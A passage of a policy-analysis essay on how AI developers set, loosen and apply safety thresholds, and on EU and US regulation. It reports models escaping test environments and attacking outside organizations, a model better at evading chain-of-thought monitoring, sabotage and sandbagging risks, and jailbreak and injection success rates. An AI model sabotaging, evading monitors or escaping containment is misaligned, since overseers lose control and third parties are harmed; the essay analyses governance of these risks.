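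The company therefore loosened its criterion just before applying it, and the change may have decided whether it passed. That is threshold drift even if Anthropic was right about the risk. Anthropic did publish the amendment and its reason before the release, so outsiders could object. An independent reviewer could have settled the matter better by assessing Anthropic's security against both versions of the standard.

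### February 2026: the lower threshold disappears

Until version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

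On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold. To cross the remaining one, AI would have to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also made the written case a recommendation for the whole industry.

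Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. The second was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a study in which RAND, a research organization, judged that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

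Some evidence suggests that this was a correction. Karnofsky says he began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, long before anyone had tested Opus 4.6. Anthropic also continued to examine the danger in its new Risk Reports, which cover sabotage by AI systems, a separate risk category under version 3.0. On the other hand, when a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the cautious response is to act as if it has. Anthropic did this for biological weapons in May 2025, but it removed the threshold for AI research.

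The change raised the threshold and weakened the consequence when the company could see that a model was close, so it is better described as drift, partly offset by more disclosure. Williams and Freund also note that version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological risks without explanation.

### April and July 2026: what counts as doubling?

The remaining threshold depended on doubling the pace of progress, and readers pointed out that this was ambiguous. In April, Anthropic specified that AI capabilities as a whole must improve twice as fast, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

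The policy illustrates the difference with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, the improvement in one year would be

9² = 81 times

Now suppose that AI tools double researchers' productivity, and that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rises 9 times in a year. Computing power still only triples. The combined improvement is 27 times. Progress compounds, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

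log 27 / log 9 = 1.5

Researchers are twice as productive, but the pace is 1.5 times the baseline, well short of the threshold. Anthropic said it had always meant the harder reading and did not consider the change significant. It acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the redefinition involved "some substantive changes".

The July revision dealt with another ambiguous case. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, explaining that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the overall trend may continue.

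That reasoning is sound for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic ruled out one way of crossing the threshold when its models were close to it. In its next Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15, a week after the revision took effect, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

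The July change looks more like a correction than the February change does, for two reasons. Anthropic disclosed it, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a separate section on the new definition. More importantly, Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the threshold under the narrower definition, so if it had revised the definition to avoid that finding, the attempt failed.

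### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky's defense of version 3.0 frankly describes working under the old version. The higher thresholds implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much as a pause would.

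A finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have done the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But he expected the pressure to grow as models improved, and he wanted risk assessors to be able to report a high risk without shutting down the company.

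He also argues that rigid commitments can reduce safety. A company that promises a specific safeguard years ahead may have to keep building it after learning that something else matters more. He worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of weights drew effort away from dull, general improvements to security. Staff who consider a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose. In his view, the old policy worked best when its goals were hard but achievable. One such goal, making Claude resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks, led many separate teams to cooperate.

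He argues against a unilateral pause because he expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If Anthropic paused then, he thinks, governments would dismiss it as alarmist and competitors would carry on. He prefers to change the policy openly and early, because abandoning it at the last moment would teach other companies that they can drop such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He grants that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but does not believe anyone can specify them reliably now.

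Karnofsky has a point about timing, since an early revision is easier to trust than a late one. He also describes how a burdensome result can tempt the person doing the measuring. Anthropic made the result less burdensome, but the temptation is at least as good a reason to give the measuring to somebody else. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once the plants no longer chose and paid them, even though the pollution limits and penalties stayed the same. Karnofsky does favor outside review, but he considers it experimental. Version 3.0 required it only for a model that crossed the AI research threshold, and only if Anthropic had removed so much from the public report that readers could not judge its conclusions.

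### What GovAI's researchers dispute and accept

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed version 3.0 in their own names on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They mainly object to the loss of the pause commitment. Breaking that commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action from regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk, and then releases the model anyway, will not provoke the same reaction. They therefore think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

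They also object that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from its public reports. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic had specified the comparison in advance, which is good practice, but it also built the method, ran the comparison and declared the goal met.

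Williams and Freund list several commitments Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They add that if the problem really is competition between companies, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. They fear that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

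Even so, they accept much of Karnofsky's case, including that one company's restraint may achieve little if others race ahead. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old footnote allowed it an exception. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option to a commitment nobody expects the company to honor. They also point out that Anthropic lowered no safeguard already in use, and that its Risk Reports cover models it uses only internally, which no other leading company did in a structured way. Their view of the new version was rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied it.

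Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that its commitment was binding. Retreating openly was better than retreating secretly, but people who had joined or supported the company because of the promise could not undo those choices, and the retreat makes Anthropic's new promises less credible.

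### November 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had reached its AI research threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies doing so to describe their main risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold.

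Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both findings can be true, because Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly owes much to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The November 10 finding relied on an expected doubling. Allowing this makes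 sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test results.

Outsiders can hardly check a finding of this kind. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The secrecy is less suspicious than usual because Anthropic was declaring a danger, not denying one. But a company could also use private forecasts to declare that a threshold had not been met.

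Karnofsky had predicted that honest findings would be easier to reach once they had milder consequences, and the episode fits his prediction. For a company at this threshold, the policy lists plans such as ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, tests of whether Claude behaves as intended, and Risk Reports with outside review. It recommends much more demanding measures for the industry, including safeguards that even a company's chief executive could not get around, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt those on its own. Under version 2.2, crossing the higher AI research threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop until it had security that it did not know how to build. It is hard to believe that it would have announced crossing that threshold as readily under those terms, nine days before its shares began trading.

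### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as humans intend. He said no security incident had prompted the decision.

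The delay was narrower than some headlines suggested. It applied to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Customers could still use the current models (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, a change that may set it back more than the six-week delay.

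Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it also plans an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait will work as a checkpoint only if testers' findings during those 14 days can extend it.

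### Did the policy require the delay?

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must delay a model in only two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

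The November 10 finding might have satisfied the first half of the first condition, because Anthropic expected such models. The second half is very unlikely to have been met, given Amodei's description of leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and offers them as a first move toward the legislation he proposes there. He does not present the delay as an obligation under the policy.

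So the policy permitted the delay but did not require it. Since April it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would pause even while it was committed to doing so, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that it would not slow down on its own. It did slow down, after dropping the commitment. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself.

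A voluntary delay is still a poor substitute for a checkpoint. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which he does not define that standard or specify who will judge whether the company has reached it. He is willing to extend the delay if necessary, but he could also end it on schedule before the work was finished, and few people outside Anthropic would know.

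Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2 and still lists version 3.4 as current, so the thresholds and the conditions for a compulsory delay have not changed since July. A new framework on the pace of AI development is due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining of a new model is due to start the same month. If Anthropic publishes its standard for that model before training begins, outsiders will be able to compare the result with a dated criterion, rather than having to trust that the model was held to a standard published later.

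## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI: other criteria set by the developer

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also write their own pass criteria, test their own models and decide what to release. The latest versions of their frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Of the three companies, only OpenAI makes clear who makes the final decision.

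| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of current version | April 2025 | April 17, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
| Who judges the model | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations | Google's staff, with outside experts "as needed" | xAI, with no group named |
| Who decides | Senior management | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
| Who can overrule the decision | The board | Not stated | Not stated |
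| What failing requires | Adequate safeguards before release and, at the higher level, during development | Adequate safeguards before release and, for some risks, before risky internal use | No further development or release until xAI judges the risk acceptable |

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI rates its models for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated Critical could open up new routes. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

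The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. Management makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the framework commits the company to little because it never specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. An adviser who thinks the safeguards are too weak therefore has no agreed level of certainty to cite.

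OpenAI has also changed the list of dangers. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion, model autonomy, cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added self-improvement and moved several less understood dangers to a research list with no High or Critical level, including autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It dropped persuasion altogether (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), saying it would address it through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations.

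This is defensible, because it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be before it causes a catastrophe. But OpenAI had already rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release. Google and xAI still list harmful manipulation among their main risks.

### Astra: a level declared as a precaution

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

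OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but kept developing the model. It also set up monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and to interrupt dangerous activity.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model was Critical, the first it had rated at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. If the August warning had been a false alarm, OpenAI would have restricted its work for a few weeks unnecessarily, a small burden for a model that might be able to break into well-protected systems by itself. That fits Karnofsky's prediction about mild consequences.

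The safeguards are harder to judge than the rating. The 2025 critique pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still tightening its controls when it already had one. In November it also rated two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for admitting that the new Astra was also High for self-improvement, but highlights OpenAI's finding that this model was better than the previous one at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. They may be good enough, but OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, made that judgement itself and had not published how reliable the monitors had to be.

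### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause harm in that way. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

A model might cross a critical level between full assessments, so Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels and checks models against them with what it calls early warning evaluations. In a hypothetical case, Google believes that a model would reach the critical level for cyberattacks at a score of about 80% on a hacking test, and scores have been rising by 15 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 65% would give it roughly one assessment's notice. A model that scored 67% would trigger a closer analysis and a response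 plan, which usually means preparing safeguards.

However, if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Google could move the threshold to 72%, so that the same model would no longer trigger it. This can be sensible, since staff soon ignore alerts that trigger too early. Google also allows for adjusting the thresholds when progress speeds up. But it already allows itself to move a threshold just after a model has crossed it, and it does not promise to publish the old and new values.

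A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The unnamed governance function must accept this argument before release. For misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, Google requires these safeguards only before external release. It can also give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. Like the Pentagon's early F-35 orders, this testing takes place outside the main checkpoint, though on a far smaller scale.

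A model reaches Google's threshold for accelerating AI research only if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Anthropic's threshold also covers an acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen, which allows an earlier warning.

### Is a precise number demanding?

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to have two numeric pass marks. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with what it says it believes in a neutral setting.

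The MASK pass mark was very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time on xAI's modified version of the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version of the framework with the same pass mark, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model might answer honestly under this kind of pressure and still sabotage its developer's work.

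The limit of 1 in 20 was stricter, but a determined user can ask more than once. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 rewordings would get at least one answer about 51% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but one answer may be enough to do harm.

xAI set no pass mark for some tests on which Grok did badly. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the openly malicious tasks in a test that covers fraud and cybercrime. In another test, 33% of attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions succeeded. On a test of practical virology, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a draft from February of that year, had left the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Grok 4.20 scored 54% before safeguards. If xAI had adopted the 15% mark, the model could have passed only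 with filters that blocked most of its correct answers.

Even the two marks xAI adopted were not strictly binding, because the company allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified. xAI planned to add more marks, but the June 2026 version dropped the original two, and the decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

There is no sign that xAI made this change to rescue a failing model, since Grok 4.20 was well within the MASK limit. Judgement can also allow for a flawed test, unlike a fixed number. The new wording is firmer about consequences too, because xAI now promises not to develop or release a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. But outsiders can't tell what result xAI would consider unacceptable. The old numbers were weak, but critics could see that and compare each new Grok model with them.

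### Criteria that move with competitors

A company can also weaken its criteria without rewriting them, by comparing its model's risk with that of a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to this kind of marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than total risk, but find it unusual to use competitors as the baseline. In aviation, for example, an airline could not persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

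A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but still let it lower its requirements in response to a competitor with weaker ones.

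Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk from its own model is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not commit to announcing the change or to keeping its safeguards stronger than other developers'.

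Anthropic's 2023 clause allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, a less careful competitor at the same threshold was enough to justify loosening them, though Anthropic would then also press for regulation. The 2026 policy replaced this with commitments to match competitors that do better. Besides having to delay a model in two situations, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay anything in that case.

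### How small steps add up

Three companies, A, B and C, each follow a rule that a new model may raise the expected yearly harm from cybercrime by at most $10 million compared with the models already available. That expected harm starts at $20 million.

| Release | Added since the last release | Added since the start | Total yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 million | $9 million | $29 million |
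| B | $9 million | $18 million | $38 million |
| C | $9 million | $27 million | $47 million |

Every release passes under the rule, but after a second round of similar releases the total is $74 million, almost four times the starting level. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. Standards can also fall suddenly if one company's careless release gives several others an excuse to lower their safeguards at once.

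If the companies measured from the original $20 million instead, B's release would fail. But B could fairly object that half the added harm came from A. A limit on the total therefore needs someone to divide it among the companies, and none of them has the authority to do that.

The clauses also require knowledge that companies rarely have. To use one properly, a company must establish that a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Competitors may keep their safeguards secret, and a company that underestimates those safeguards will relax its own too far. Relaxing safeguards can also raise the total risk even when a competitor's model is already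 unsafe, because some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and criminals can combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

### The case against halting alone

The companies reply that strict safeguards at one company may achieve little if others do without them. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards would reduce the risk less if a competitor's model had none. Google recommends very strong security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic goes further and warns that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

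This is a good argument against a long halt by one company when the same criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards. It is a much weaker reason to drop an inexpensive filter, because a company can keep the filter and still compete. It also shows only that one company cannot fix the problem alone, not that the resulting risk is acceptable. Anthropic partly concedes this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

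All three companies in the example could make the same argument and continue because each expects the others to, even if all of them would rather stop together. Anthropic tries to avoid this by promising to match safer competitors, but its promises apply only when it has strong evidence of what those competitors are doing. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

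## European and US law: company-written criteria and proposals for a regulator's veto

No European or US law yet sets a level of catastrophic risk at which an AI developer must stop. The laws in force mostly require developers to write their own criteria, publish them and keep to them. The European Commission can already restrict a dangerous model, and three bills in the US Congress would give federal officials a similar power, but officials with that power still need a rule for when to use it.

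### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm to public health or safety, for example. The Act does not specify how much of this risk is acceptable.

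Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. A company that signs must "describe and justify" how it will decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable. It has to cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company defines risk tiers based on what a model can do, then explains how it will use them to decide and why this will keep the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

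The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Without the second requirement, a company whose model had reached its highest tier would have no further criterion to apply. The company still chooses how far above its model the next tier is.

When a company revises its framework, it must add a dated changelog explaining how and why, and send the unredacted text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore learns about a loosened criterion quickly, but the company does not need the office's approval.

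Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means.

### Can the Commission reject a weak criterion?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

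The Commission doesn't approve criteria before a release, but it can challenge weak ones. The code requires the tiers to be appropriate and the company to justify them, so the Commission can argue that a very lenient tier breaks the code. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, so a company could follow its own framework and still break the law. The Commission can also require a company to act, regardless of the company's own threshold, if an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

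The Commission therefore has the legal power to do more than punish a company for departing from its own framework, but it would have to argue its case without a published risk limit to cite. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 100 chance each year of a cyberattack costing €10 billion, and the Commission thinks the limit should be 1 in 10,000. Neither figure appears in the Act or the code, so the company could defend its own in court as a reasonable judgement. The Commission would have a much easier case if it had published a limit beforehand.

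Under the Act, a company in talks with the Commission can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The company could then no longer drop them because a competitor had dropped its own.

The first enforcement cases may not resolve the question about weak criteria. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the Act's first real test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December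 or January. As of December 6, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

The dispute so far is about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies win this dispute, a checkpoint in EU law will do little about harm that a model causes before its release. If they lose, the Commission will have established that it can examine internal testing, but not necessarily that it can reject a threshold as too lenient.

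### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that covers the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to hire any.

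The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day that would have failed the old one, and explain the change four weeks later. Still, a legal duty to justify changes is an improvement, because Zhu found that companies' own accounts omitted many of them.

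New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules for published frameworks are similar to California's. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

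Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Annual audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an auditor checking compliance with a weak criterion would find no violation if the company had followed it.

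None of the three laws fixes a level of acceptable risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies which dangers a framework must cover. It sets a threshold for severity, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but no maximum probability. One company could accept a 1 in 20 chance of such an incident each year and another 1 in 10,000, and both could satisfy the law if they published their criteria and kept to them.

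California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The threat of fines makes a framework's promises more credible, but also gives the company a reason to promise less. xAI dropped its two numerical pass marks in June 2026, five months after the law took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but a company's lawyers would probably prefer "an overall judgment" to a number that a state attorney general can check.

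This weakness matters more as legislators come to rely on company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies accountable, and it grades twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to determine what each commits its company to do. A legislature that did a similar assessment could at least set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

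### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although the directive did not order a general withdrawal. Anthropic received it on June 12, the same week it had released the model widely. The directive used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more advanced model that Anthropic had offered to only a few customers.

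The ban applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The company turned off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls.

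The government did not publicly identify a standard that the models had failed. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the department never explained the restrictions.

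The government may have had a good reason for the order, such as intelligence that a foreign group planned to use the model for an attack. Officials would have needed to keep that intelligence secret, but they could still have published the criterion they applied to it. Without a published criterion, nobody outside the government can tell whether the order was a false stop. Anthropic did not know what to fix, and other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid a similar order. An export control was also a strange choice. If the danger was that Fable 5 could help criminals break into computers, a ban on foreign users would have left it available to American criminals.

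Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme that let federal officials examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Anthropic therefore faced a voluntary checkpoint before release and an unexplained compulsory one afterwards. A company in that position has good reason to cooperate with officials but no published standard to prepare for.

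### The White House accord

In September 2026, the White House took another voluntary step, the Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages companies across the industry to adopt measures like one Amodei had proposed shortly before, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

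These steps cover who examines a company, but not what the examiner must find before a model can go ahead. An auditor could start work on time, find that a company's safeguards are weak, and report this to managers who had never agreed what result would make them stop. The accord may still help, because outsiders who learn how companies make these decisions will be better able to write criteria later.

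### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

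| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criterion | Largely the company, as there are no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, through its conditions for approval | The government |
| Who measures | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
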